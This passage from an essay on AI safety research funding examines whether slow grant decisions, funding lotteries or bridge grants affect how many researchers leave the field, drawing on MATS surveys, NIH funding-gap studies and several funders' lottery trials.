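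The group may also have lost a second source of money because of the LTFF's silence. A few weeks earlier, the director had spoken to an individual donor who could have paid for a full year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money and took the delay as a sign that it doubted the project. Although the donor's wealth did not depend on the LTFF's, the fund's silence was delaying the donor's decision. A short message from the fund about its finances might have been enough to bring the donor in.

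The director blamed burnout as well as the delay. He wrote that even with full funding he would not have wanted to be in charge the next time the group had to raise money. A commenter who knew the group, however, thought lack of money was the whole explanation. A prompt grant might have given the group another year, and perhaps time to find a successor, but it probably would not have kept the director in the job for long. The director thought funders could improve matters more easily by communicating better than by deciding faster.

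In this case, the field lost a service more than a person. The director went on to start Ashgro, which sponsors AI safety projects, and the charity behind AI Safety Support kept supporting its other projects. But one researcher had hoped the group would be able to sponsor British work visas, and said its closure might affect a decision to move to the UK.

### Three cases of rejection or lost money

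The most detailed account of a researcher leaving is rmoehn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He had spent four years trying to enter the field. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. The LTFF and another small fund then rejected his applications, and he knew of no alignment organization that would hire him to work remotely from southern Japan, where he lived. He needed about $5,000 a month, so one of the example fund's $35,000 grants would have supported him for about seven months.

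He blames mostly himself and does not mention a slow decision. His results had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. He had a bachelor's degree, knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers, and had jumped between topics. He also lived far from where alignment researchers meet and, for family reasons, did not want to move. He could have gone back to part-time work while he filled the gaps in his knowledge, but he no longer felt like it. He doubted whether his research was useful, whereas he could tell when software worked.

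Money still mattered. AI Safety Camp, where newcomers join research projects, had accepted him and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find funding for the three months it would take. A grant would have kept him in research longer, though probably not permanently.

By October 2020 he was back in the field, coordinating applications for the next camp. A later comment on the LessWrong version of *I'm leaving AI alignment* mentions projects "we're sponsoring" at Ashgro, so he seems to have ended up at the organization that AI Safety Support's director founded. Anyone counting departures from the field in 2020 would have included him, though he had left only research.

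Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in safety research, closed in 2025 for lack of money. Over about a year, it had applied to every major funder of such work and several minor ones. Its staff describe getting little or no feedback, though not long waits for decisions, and could only guess at the funders' reasons. They thought funders might worry that a badly handled call could discourage a senior researcher from safety work. With little money left, they decided not to redesign the project around objections they had not heard.

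The funders may simply have judged Arkose a poor use of money. Its staff had held calls with 311 professionals, of whom 52 percent gave feedback, straight after the first call. Of those, 78 percent said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. If nobody else benefited, that is 41 percent of all the professionals called. Data on later career changes would have been much stronger evidence. A commenter asked whether Arkose had tracked these, but it has published no such figures.

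The collapse of FTX nearly ended AI Safety Camp. The camp froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded the return of grants paid for with FTX money. Its *Funding Case* reports that it froze a year's salary for three staff members. The operations coordinator had to leave, and the other two ran the next edition as volunteers. In early 2024, with 130 people working on 26 projects, the camp warned that its organizers were running out of savings and would not run another edition without funding.

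The money problem was real, but the LTFF had a different reason for turning the camp down. Oliver Habryka, the manager who assessed it, wrote that he was much less excited by the project leaders and research directions for an edition in about 2023 than by those of earlier years. An employee of Apollo Research, a safety nonprofit, disagreed strongly enough to donate €5,000, and said that four of the six people on his team had attended a camp. The camp also had poor relations with Open Philanthropy. In the comments on the camp's *Funding Case*, one organizer acknowledged that he had not helped by publicly criticizing Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies.

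The camp survived, and its organizers announced a tenth edition in April 2024. A list of posts about AI Safety Camp includes further appeals from December 2024 and January 2025. More recently, the camp was raising money for its twelfth edition, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund matching donations until the end of March 2026. The operations coordinator is the only person documented as having left, and there is no public record of where that person went.

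If the camp had closed, the field would mainly have lost people who had not yet joined it. In the *Funding Case* for the eleventh edition, Ariel Gil, whose project on AI standards began at a camp, guessed that without it he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. This is weak evidence, because it is one grateful participant's guess.

### Most trainees stay, as far as anyone can tell

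The best counts come from MATS, whose main program lasts about three months.

| People surveyed | When they answered | Replies | Working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates of the first four programs | Early to mid-2024 | 72 (46%) | 78%, including 29% as independent researchers |
| Participants in a four-month extension in 2024 | About five months after it ended | 18 of 36 (50%) | 61% full-time, another 22% to some extent |

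The graduates in MATS's first survey had finished the program between about six months and two years earlier. The response rate implies roughly 157 graduates, of whom 72 replied, and about 56 of those (78 percent) were still in alignment. The true share would be 36 percent if all the nonrespondents had left the field and 90 percent if they had all stayed. People who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, so the true share is probably below 78 percent, but we can't tell from the survey how far below.

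MATS has since said that it was tracing graduates individually, mostly through public information, which should give a more complete picture. When it advertised its summer 2026 program, MATS said about 80 percent of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. A survey from the third quarter of 2025 adds little, since MATS's analysis places nearly all respondents at AI safety organizations in one table but only "50–80%+" in the summary.

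The MATS extension is the closest thing to a study of people living on a single grant. To join, researchers needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and independent funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Five months after it ended, six of the 18 people who replied to MATS were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs and three had no paid position. MATS attributed the lack of paid positions partly to a shortage of safety jobs, and also to weak backup plans, gaps in skills and the difficulty of moving from a supervised program into industry.

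The MATS extension is a poor test of the grant process because anyone who failed to get a grant, or did not hear in time, could not take part. Fourteen of the 50 applicants did not get in, and MATS does not report how many of them lacked funding. The later careers of those who lacked funding would be the most informative.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses a broader dataset of 647 people who took part in nine fellowships in AI safety and AI policy. About 11 percent of them did another fellowship afterward, and the share still working in AI safety was similar to MATS's figure. However, the data came from LinkedIn profiles and covered an estimated third to a half of all alumni. People who left the field after a short fellowship may well have omitted it from their profiles, so the dataset could undercount them.

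Researchers can also stay in the field but remain in temporary work. In a 2026 forum comment that collected the available figures, Bene describes a "gig economy" in which people move from fellowship to grant to fellowship. By one projection, fellowships would offer 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026. If a typical place lasts three months, that would be about 560 full-time years of work, equivalent to roughly half the field's staff in the 2025 estimate. Bene also reports that 63 percent of past MATS participants applied for independent research funding immediately after their program, so delays at a small-grant fund could affect most of a graduating class.

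Nobody seems to have surveyed people who left alignment about why they left. The nearest evidence is what people still in the field say about their difficulties. One MATS graduate had applied for suitable safety jobs for years and found that "working with short term grants is too stressful." In a survey at the end of the MATS extension, 30 to 50 percent of respondents mentioned worries about funding and stability, but at least 60 percent worried about their technical readiness or about competition for jobs. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk* reports a small survey in Australia and New Zealand. Respondents rated a lack of well-paid local jobs as their biggest barrier, followed by a lack of mentors, and rated difficulty with funding lower.

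### Would they have left anyway?

Better pay elsewhere is an obvious alternative explanation. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average stipend for a PhD student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Faster grant decisions would not close that gap. People with secure jobs move too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the field's largest funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He was not waiting for a grant, and he stayed in the field.

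Some people move the other way. *Reflections on AISI* reports that a researcher decided to leave the UK government's institute for family reasons and start a nonprofit in California. The move probably meant giving up a government salary for one that depends on donations.

High pay at the leading AI companies has a limited effect on newcomers because few of them get an offer. Most extension participants had hoped to work at such a company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join one and succeeded. One person got a technical job at a leading company, but not in safety. Money was also not the main attraction for many newcomers. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of MATS graduates said they would have taken part without a stipend.

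It is hard to say how many people move from safety to "capabilities" work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Only 1.4 percent of respondents to the 2024 survey were doing capabilities work. The fellowship dataset's creator estimated that 4.5 percent of alumni were at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. MATS's career records show about eight graduates in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, which implies about 10 percent in capabilities if 80 percent are in safety. The definitions differ, but the survey figure is the lowest of the three, as one would expect if people who move to capabilities work don't answer the survey. None of these figures shows whether the lack of a grant contributed to any of these moves.

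A shortage of jobs probably explains more of the losses among newcomers than pay does. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 program. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out. Experienced people are arriving as well. The professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked for 15 years on average. When capable applicants far outnumber jobs, most of them will go elsewhere however quickly funders reply.

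The surplus can also reduce how much the field loses when someone leaves. If three of the 30 people chosen by the example fund take other jobs while they wait, the fund can pay the applicants ranked 31st to 33rd instead. The field then loses only the difference between the two groups' work, which may be small. This applies less to experienced staff. Employers say they mainly want people who can work with little supervision, and such people are hard to replace with recent graduates of training programs.

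Burnout is common but hard to separate from funding. In a survey described in Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026), 59 percent of respondents reported burnout and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was about 80 self-selected people, and *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?* (2026) notes that it included people in other fields, such as animal welfare. The same essay describes someone already well connected in AI safety who was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but quickly burned out and moved back toward a more conventional path. The problem seems to have been that this person's work and social life had merged, and the account does not mention a grant.

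Bene compares these results with a survey of 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*, in which 51 percent had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to work. If postdocs whose work has nothing to do with human extinction are just as likely to want to quit, insecure jobs may be a large part of the problem in both groups. The questions were not the same, so the comparison is loose. But it means that funding uncertainty may sometimes drive people out by causing burnout, in which case the two are not competing explanations. AI Safety Support's director, for example, was exhausted partly by the prospect of having to raise money again.

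The remaining alternative is that people leave because research suits them poorly, which is largely what rmoehn describes. Some of these departures are useful sorting of the kind any competitive field produces. But a slow funder can make the sorting worse, because the first to give up may be those with the best offers elsewhere or the smallest savings, rather than those least suited to research. In 2023 the founder of a new safety nonprofit argued that almost nobody with a family or an established career would risk independent research.

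If delay is the problem, departures should cluster between the end of one grant and the decision on the next, and should be more common among people with a single funder. If pay is the problem, people should also leave in the middle of a grant. A funder could test the effect of delay by tracing everyone it approved and comparing those who waited three weeks with those who waited six months, though it would have to allow for borderline applications taking longer to assess. EA Funds presumably still has the dates for the LTFF's grants, but nobody has published such a comparison.

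### Do the NIH estimates apply?

An independent alignment researcher on one grant is at least as exposed to a funding gap as a trainee in a laboratory with a single R01 grant. In the NIH study by Tham and colleagues, a gap raised the share of these trainees with no US work by about 6 percentage points, to roughly 16%.

As far as anyone can tell, it is a coincidence that that figure resembles the 17 percent of MATS extension participants who had no paid position. MATS had no comparison group, and because the 17 percent is three people out of 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 41 percent.

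The bigger problem is that the NIH study measured the wrong outcome for alignment. A postdoc trained to run experiments on mice may struggle to find other work quickly, whereas many alignment researchers can write software and may have a new job within weeks. Tax records would then show no harm even if the researcher never returned to alignment. A funding gap could therefore cause less unemployment in alignment than in biomedicine while driving more people to leave the field.

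Pay also affects whether researchers return. People who stayed in paid work after a gap in NIH funding earned less than their counterparts, but an alignment researcher who leaves for a technology company will often earn more and may be reluctant to go back to a six-month grant. If the new job is on a safety team, the move may not be a loss to the field.

Alignment grants also run out much more often, every six months at the example fund compared with every four or five years for an R01. Suppose that one in five grants is followed by a gap, as in the NIH study, and that each gap adds 6 points to the chance of leaving. Each grant ending then adds 0.2 × 0.06, or about 1.2 points. Someone who faces one ending in four years has about a 1 percent chance of being driven out. Someone who faces eight has a chance of about 9 percent:

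1 − (1 − 0.012)⁸ ≈ 0.09

This calculation wrongly treats the endings as independent. A person who has survived three gaps probably has savings, patience or a helpful spouse, so 9 percent may be too high for a given effect per gap.

Many of the people pushed out of US work by gaps in NIH funding seem to have gone abroad. In alignment, MATS found that participants from outside the United States consistently listed visas, location and funding among their worries. But 45 percent of extension participants already worked remotely. Someone who goes home to India can continue the same project if the money arrives, which would be much harder for a biologist who needs a laboratory.

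Finally, the NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study. The LTFF turned down most of its applicants, so a large share of the people who run out of money in alignment were probably rejected rather than funded late. The studies of near misses are more relevant to them, but provide little evidence about who leaves research altogether.

### How large is the loss?

A rough estimate of how many people the field loses to funding gaps needs four numbers:

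people lost per year = people living on grants × grant endings per person per year × share of endings followed by a gap × extra chance of leaving after a gap

None of these values is known for alignment research. The two sets below are guesses, except for the one-in-five gap rate and the 6-point effect, which come from the NIH study.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People living on grants | 300 | 300 |
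| Grant endings per person per year | 1 | 2 |
| Share of endings followed by a gap | 20% | 40% |
| Extra chance of leaving the field after a gap | 6 points | 20 points |
| People lost per year | about 4 | 48 |

The high figure looks too high. MATS had trained 446 people over four years when it reported that about 80 percent of its alumni were in the field, which leaves roughly 90 outside it, or just over 20 a year. That number covers every reason for leaving, including pay, family, burnout and poor fit. MATS is only one route into grant-funded research, so losses across the field could be higher. But it is a major source of independent researchers, and it would be surprising if funding gaps alone drove out more than twice as many people each year as MATS loses for all reasons.

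This evidence is consistent with losing between a handful and a couple of dozen people a year, or about 1 to 4 percent of the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety in 2025. The loss could be serious if those who leave were about to become good research leaders, or minor if other applicants of similar ability replace them. The range excludes people who never applied because they could not take the risk, and they may outnumber those who leave.

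The most useful missing figure is the number of people whose pay depends on a grant that will end within a year. The careers organization 80,000 Hours has collected information on the workforce since 2024, but Bene could find no published totals by type of employment. Funders would need to report how often grantees run out of money before the next funding decision, and how long the slowest tenth of applicants wait. Someone would also have to trace applicants who turned down approved grants or withdrew before a decision, ask what they did instead, and check a year or two later whether they had returned to the field.

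## Would a funding lottery keep more researchers?

A lottery by itself would probably keep few extra researchers, because choosing grants partly by chance doesn't let a fund afford more of them. Nobody seems to have compared attrition under a lottery with attrition under ordinary review. The stronger case for a lottery is that reviewers cannot reliably rank proposals of similar quality, and that scientists spend a great deal of time trying to finish just above the funding line. A lottery would also let funders measure attrition much better than they can now.

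### How a partial lottery works

In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major government funder to award grants partly by chance. Its Explorer Grants support unconventional health research with NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, set out the procedure:

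1. Applicants send in six pages, which reach the reviewers without names.
2. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is viable and could transform its field.
3. Proposals with at least two yes votes enter the draw, and the council declines the rest.
4. Staff give each remaining proposal a random number in a spreadsheet and fund them from the smallest number upward until the money runs out.
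5. The council tells each applicant whether the proposal was declined, fundable but not funded, or funded.

This is a lottery among passing proposals, since the panel removes the weak ones and every winner is then drawn at random from the rest. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, awards its small grants this way. In a full lottery, nobody would review the proposals. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) write in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* that they know of no funder that has run one.

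Some funders let reviewers pick a few winners before the draw. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany did this in "Experiment!", a program for risky ideas, from 2017 until the program ended in 2021. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and staff then drew the same number from a drum containing all the eligible ones.

In a tie-breaking lottery, reviewers rank all the proposals and chance decides only between those they cannot separate. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) tried this in a postdoctoral fellowship program from 2018 to 2020, then extended it to all its schemes (Research Professional News, *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate*). Its research council may draw lots when it can fund only some of a group of equally good proposals (SNSF, *Evaluation enhanced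 and standardised*). Such ties are uncommon. In one set of fellowship applications, Swiss panels drew lots for only 8 of 134 (*Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*). In simulations by Feliciani and colleagues, tie-breaking lotteries produced much the same results as ordinary review, so adopting one is unlikely to have much effect on who leaves.

### How well can reviewers rank proposals?

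Reviewers can usually recognize very strong and very weak proposals, but they disagree about many of those in between. Graves, Barnett and Clarke estimated how much chance variation in panel members' scores affected the outcomes of about 2,700 Australian applications for health research grants. They found that 9 percent would always have been funded, 61 percent never, and 29 percent only some of the time. Of the 620 proposals that received grants, 59 percent were in this uncertain group.

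More reviewers would make scores more consistent. In an experiment described in the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience* (2025), consistency rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. By the standard formula for averaging scores, reaching 0.9 would take about 40 reviewers per proposal, which a field of a few hundred people could not supply.

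A funder can instead estimate how uncertain each ranking is. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) calculates an expected rank for each proposal and a range that probably contains its true rank. Proposals of similar quality whose ranges include the funding line go into a draw.

Scores also predict little about later results among good proposals. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes a study of top-scoring NIH grants, which found that choosing among them by score worked essentially no better than choosing at random. The study covered only top-scoring grants, so it doesn't show that reviewers can't spot bad proposals. It supports a lottery among good proposals much more strongly than a lottery among all proposals.

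Coe reasonably objects in *Metascience comes of age* that a proposal scoring 0.2 of a mark higher is probably slightly better, and that a funder who ignores a difference of 0.2 needs a reason not to ignore a difference of one mark or ten. Heyard and colleagues' method provides that reason by using the amount of disagreement among reviewers to determine which differences to ignore. But a lottery still gives up a little expected quality, so the funder has to gain something in return.

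### How applications use up the value of grants

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) makes the most careful argument that funders do gain something from competitive proposals. It treats a grant round as a contest in which scientists "bid" with the effort they put into proposals. A scientist with a good idea can write a convincing proposal more easily than one with a poor idea, so proposals help the funder find good ideas. But the funder has no other use for the proposals, and most of the time spent on them is lost to research.

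Suppose that reviewers make no mistakes. If two weeks' work were enough to win, a scientist just below the line would spend three weeks and overtake someone. Others would respond, and the effort needed to win would rise until the weakest winner had spent as much on the application as the grant was worth. Scientists with better ideas reach the same standard more cheaply and keep part of the benefit. With the cost function that Gross and Bergstrom use in their examples:

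research lost by a winner = v\*² ÷ v

Here v is the value of the winner's project and v\* is the value of the weakest project that wins. For the weakest winner, v equals v\* and the application uses up the whole value of the grant.

The table applies this formula to their example, in which the best possible project is worth 1 and good ideas are rarer than mediocre ones.

| Per grant | Contest, 45% funded | Contest, 15% funded | Lottery, 45% qualify and 15% funded |
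|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the project | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Research lost to applications | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

When the funder can support only 15 percent of applicants, a contest picks better projects but wastes much more effort. In the lottery, a qualifying applicant has a one in three chance of winning, so it is worth putting only a third as much effort into the proposal. There are three qualifying applicants for each grant, so the total effort per grant is again 0.38. The efficiency of a lottery therefore depends on how many applicants qualify, not on how many of them win.

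Real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces the waste because further polishing a strong proposal then does little to improve its chances. Private rewards such as promotion or prestige increase the waste, because applicants work harder for the grant but the funder gets no better science. A salary is probably a similar private reward, so the model implies that researchers whose salaries depend on grants will work especially hard on applications.

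Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers for illustration rather than taking them from data, and they left out the work of reviewing applications. As indirect evidence, they note that researchers spent more time applying after Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form, as one would expect if the value of winning a grant determines how much effort applicants make.

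### Do lotteries save time in practice?

Most lotteries save applicants little time. Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, and 39 percent replied. Three-quarters of respondents said the draw made no difference to how long they spent on their application, and 16 percent said they spent less time. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because it was still worth working hard to pass the panel review. From 2013 to 2019, the panels declined 308 of 394 applications, and 56 of the 86 that passed, or 65 percent, won the draw.

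Funders have not saved much time either. The Research on Research Institute interviewed leaders at six funders that had tried lotteries, and those who had used them thought the time saved was "negligible," according to Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders*. One said the process cost more because reviewers took longer to sort proposals for the draw than to pick the best. In 2025 the Metascience Unit judged the evidence too weak to call partial lotteries highly effective. Lotteries do not necessarily bring faster decisions. In the latest British Academy round for which dates are available, applications closed on November 5, 2025, and applicants waited until as late as April 15 for the results (British Academy, *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026*, 2025).

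A draw can save much more if it takes place before anyone writes a full proposal. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) studied a German foundation's program for new ideas in higher education. In 2024 the program received 6,033 short statements of interest, which took about six hours each to prepare. The foundation drew 500 and invited those applicants to write full proposals, which took 39 hours on average. Reviewers then chose 152 projects. The paper puts the total cost of applying and reviewing at €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if the foundation had asked for full proposals from the start.

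The saving is uncertain because the higher figure depends on applicants' guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal. The method also rejects more than nine in ten applicants before an expert has read their idea. That may be acceptable to a professor who has lost six hours, but it would be a poor way to decide who can afford to stay in a field.

A small fund might still save some time by drawing lots for its hardest cases. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers, for example, could have drawn lots for the borderline applications that slowed them down in 2023 as soon as they agreed that the proposals were good enough. They would still have had to read every application carefully enough to keep out harmful projects.

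### Who applies, and who wins?

The British Academy introduced its draw in 2022 and has extended the trial to 2028. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and that about 60 percent now pass the quality threshold. Researchers of Asian heritage submitted 19 percent of applications, up from 13 percent, and received 17 percent of awards, up from 11 percent. Their share of awards is still 2 points below their share of applications, so most of the change seems to come from who applied rather than from the draw.

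Unless the number of awards also grew, the rise in applications must have cut the success rate in the British Academy's scheme by almost half. The draw may have encouraged people who would otherwise never have applied, which is a benefit, but it has probably also increased the number of people rejected.

A lottery cannot remove bias from the reviews that decide who enters it. In 2023, the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) began drawing lots among proposals rated just below the top tier. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found that the lottery had small effects on who won funding, often too small to distinguish from chance. Men's success rate was about 2 percentage points higher than women's, but the gap would have been about 4 points if the draw had not happened to favor women.

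According to Knoke, 60 percent of the Volkswagen Foundation grantees chosen by the jury published results from their projects, as did 60 percent of those chosen by lottery. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), an account of a talk by the program's director, adds that the two groups had similar patents and career effects. The program funded only 183 projects in all, including those from before the lottery began, so a difference of 10 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The comparison suggests that the lottery did not greatly lower quality, but it included only grant winners, so it can't show whether being turned down drove researchers to leave.

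### A draw at the example fund

The example fund has 100 applicants and can make 30 grants. Suppose its reviewers fund the best 10 outright, reject the weakest 40 and put the other 50 into a draw for the remaining 20 grants. Each person in the draw has a 40 percent chance of getting a grant.

| Reviewers' ranking | Grants without a draw | Expected grants with a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
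| 11 to 30 | 20 | 8 |
| 31 to 60 | 0 | 12 |
| 61 to 100 | 0 | 0 |

The draw moves about 12 grants from applicants ranked 11–30 to applicants ranked 31–60. The fund still rejects 70 applicants. If a quarter of those rejected leave, the field loses 17 or 18 people under either scheme. The draw could change that total only if it altered how people reacted to rejection or gave more of the grants to people who would otherwise have left.

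The draw also creates sharp cutoffs. The applicant ranked 60th has a 40 percent chance and the one ranked 61st has none, though reviewers could hardly tell them apart. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) tested existing lottery designs on reviews from the SNSF and two machine-learning conferences. It found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

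Goldberg and colleagues propose that an applicant's chance of winning should rise steadily with their score. If the scores at the example fund were evenly spaced, it could still fund the top 10 outright and then lower the chance steadily from nearly 100 percent for the 11th applicant to nearly zero for the 50th. Those 40 applicants would share the same 20 grants, so their average chance would be one-half, and moving up or down one place would change an applicant's chance by only about 2.5 percentage points.

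Repeated draws are much harder on researchers who depend on consecutive short grants. Someone who needs three six-month grants in a row, with a 40 percent chance in each draw, has a 6.4 percent chance of getting all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Of the 50 people in the first draw, only about three would have 18 months of unbroken funding. If ordinary reviewers renewed a good researcher's grant 80 percent of the time, the chance of three in a row would be 51 percent.

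Lotteries suit first grants better than renewals, because a newcomer needs to win only once. With a 40 percent chance in each draw, a newcomer who can afford to keep trying has a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³) of winning at least one grant in three attempts. By the time of a renewal, reviewers can also judge what the researcher did with the first grant, so there is less uncertainty to justify a draw.

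### Does losing a draw hurt less?

Supporters of lotteries can reply that the same number of rejections might do less harm. A scientist who loses a draw knows that reviewers thought the proposal good enough to fund, and may be more willing to apply again. Narrow rejections make scientists less likely to reapply, so even a small improvement in morale could keep some of them applying.

There is little evidence that a funding lottery keeps more researchers. The British Academy's chief executive says rejected applicants have been more accepting of the result since its lottery began, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). This is encouraging, but the chief executive leads the organization running the trial, and applicants who accept a rejection may still leave research. The Volkswagen Foundation received no complaints from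 applicants, but this is weak evidence about retention because people who give up rarely write to tell the funder.

In New Zealand, only five people who had lost the draw answered the survey. Three of them thought chance was an acceptable way to award Explorer Grants, but none wanted it for other types of grant. Among winners, 78 percent found the draw acceptable, compared with 44 percent of those whom the panel had declined. Applicants' views of a lottery evidently depend a good deal on their own results. In the German program that held its draw before review, applicants were evenly split on whether they preferred it to ordinary review, but only 35 percent thought it fairer.

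Much of the possible benefit of a lottery comes from what the funder tells applicants, and a fund can tell rejected applicants how close they came without holding one. Being honest about luck may also help. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025), a study of a partial lottery for research culture funding, recommends sharing data on how much chance already affects ordinary review.

A lottery might also spare people from repeated revisions. The neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache describes a Canadian panel discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time without funding them, in The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026). He and his colleagues are trying to introduce a lottery in a small Canadian program for sleep research, and this could be a useful test in a small field.

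A researcher whose salary depended on the grant still lacks the money, however kindly the rejection is explained. Winning by chance may also help a career less. Most Volkswagen grantees saw no stigma in having won a draw, but one of the program's evaluators attributed this to the foundation's high reputation and thought a less well-known funder would have seen a different result. Grants from a small alignment fund might impress later employers less if they were awarded by lot.

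### A fairer way to measure attrition

A funding lottery divides entrants into two groups, one with grants and one without, that differ only by chance. If those without grants later leave the field at a higher rate, the missing grant is very probably the reason. This comparison is valid for everyone who entered the draw, not only for people close to a funding line, as in a study of near misses.

HERC, a health economics center at Oxford, describes the first study to use a lottery in this way. For an average of 3.8 years, the study followed 88 New Zealand researchers who had entered the Explorer Grant draw. The winners published 5 percent fewer papers than the losers, but the true effect could plausibly have been anything from 33 percent fewer to 39 percent more. The research team called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept. The study measured publications and citations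 but did not report how many people left research.

A study of attrition would need many more people. In each round, the example fund's draw would have 20 winners and 30 losers. If four winners (20 percent) and nine losers (30 percent) left the field, the difference could easily be due to chance. The fund would need about 12 rounds, with 600 people in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. That would take three years with a round every quarter, plus another year or two to see who stayed. Several funds could reach 600 people sooner by pooling their results.

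The British Academy's lottery includes more than 600 people in a single round, and the Academy is working with outside researchers to analyze the results. But its grants are worth up to about £10,000, too little to determine whether most academics keep their jobs. A lottery run by an alignment fund that pays salaries would be a much better test, if the fund tracked the losers as carefully as the winners.

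Like studies of near misses, a comparison of lottery winners and losers would not measure the harm done by waiting for an answer. To measure that, a fund with a backlog could assess applications in random order, then check whether applicants assessed later were more likely to have taken other jobs.

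## Would bridge grants keep more researchers?

A bridge grant pays a researcher whose funding has run out until her next grant or decision arrives. A lottery doesn't help her during that wait, because it only changes who gets a grant. Bridge grants would probably keep some people who now leave during funding gaps, though nobody seems to have measured how many. Their cost depends mainly on how often recipients go on to get the later grant.

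### Who pays for the missing months?

The NIH has an award called the R56, which can support a scientist while they revise an unsuccessful R01 application. It is rare, at least at the National Cancer Institute (NCI). NCI's *Number of RPG Awards* lists four R56 awards in fiscal year 2024 and one in 2025, at about $250,000 each. The institute turned down 274 applications for renewal in 2024, so very few of those scientists can have received one. (The NIH counts an R56 as a success in its published success rates even if the matching R01 application failed, so those rates slightly overstate how often the full grant arrives.)

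Universities can also pay for bridge grants from their own budgets. Tham and colleagues interviewed six heads of laboratories that had been through a funding gap. These laboratory heads knew that university bridge funding might be available, but expected the amounts to be small and unlikely to save their staff's jobs. A university may also want to be fairly sure that outside money is coming before it helps. This protects its budget, but leaves out the laboratories whose renewals are most doubtful.

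After the NIH terminated grants in 2025, some universities and foundations set up emergency funds. Keeping researchers with these funds was harder than with an ordinary bridge grant, because a terminated project may have no later grant coming. There seems to be no public count of the jobs the funds saved.

Other projects were only delayed. The NIH approves most grants for several years but releases the money one year at a time. Grant Witness's *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* (2026) counts 3,672 projects that since January 20, 2025 had waited 60 days or more for a yearly installment. Before then, fewer than 1,000 of about 50,000 installments a year came that late. A university that covered salaries during such a wait would have a good chance of getting its money back, since the NIH had already approved the project.

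An advance is bridge funding that the researcher repays out of the later grant. The NIH's 90-day allowance for spending before a grant starts already works similarly. It would be just long enough to cover the median gap of 88 days, but the university bears the loss if the renewal fails.

### Do bridges keep people in their jobs?

The best evidence on bridge grants is indirect. A second R01 protected a laboratory's staff during a funding gap, and a bridge grant should work in much the same way. But a second R01 is already in place when the first one ends, while a bridge grant may not arrive in time because the head of the laboratory may first have to persuade a dean to release it.

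Existing bridge grants evidently fall short. Some universities in the study presumably offered them, and trainees still left, even when the funding gap lasted less than 90 days. Tham and colleagues conclude that universities and laboratory heads cannot effectively cover even fairly short gaps. This is a reason to try larger grants, but it does not prove they would work, since nobody recorded which laboratories had received a bridge grant.

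Bridge grants may also come too late. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had to look for other work because funding was uncertain, and had already started a new job by the time the money was secured. Another laboratory head worked under a union contract that required the university to warn staff six months ahead if it had not yet secured their funding. A bridge grant approved in the week the old grant expires would reach those staff six months after the warning. To stop them from looking elsewhere, the university would have to promise the money much earlier, when it knows less about whether the renewal will succeed.

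To test whether bridge grants keep researchers, a university that cannot afford to help every eligible laboratory could choose among them at random, then compare how many staff stayed in the laboratories that received grants and those that did not.

### What does it cost to keep one person?

Suppose a bridge fund pays one trainee $15,000 for three months. In the NIH study, a gap raised a trainee's chance of having no US work by 6.1 percentage points. If the bridge removed that whole effect, 100 bridges would prevent about six departures:

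$15,000 ÷ 0.061 ≈ $246,000 per departure avoided

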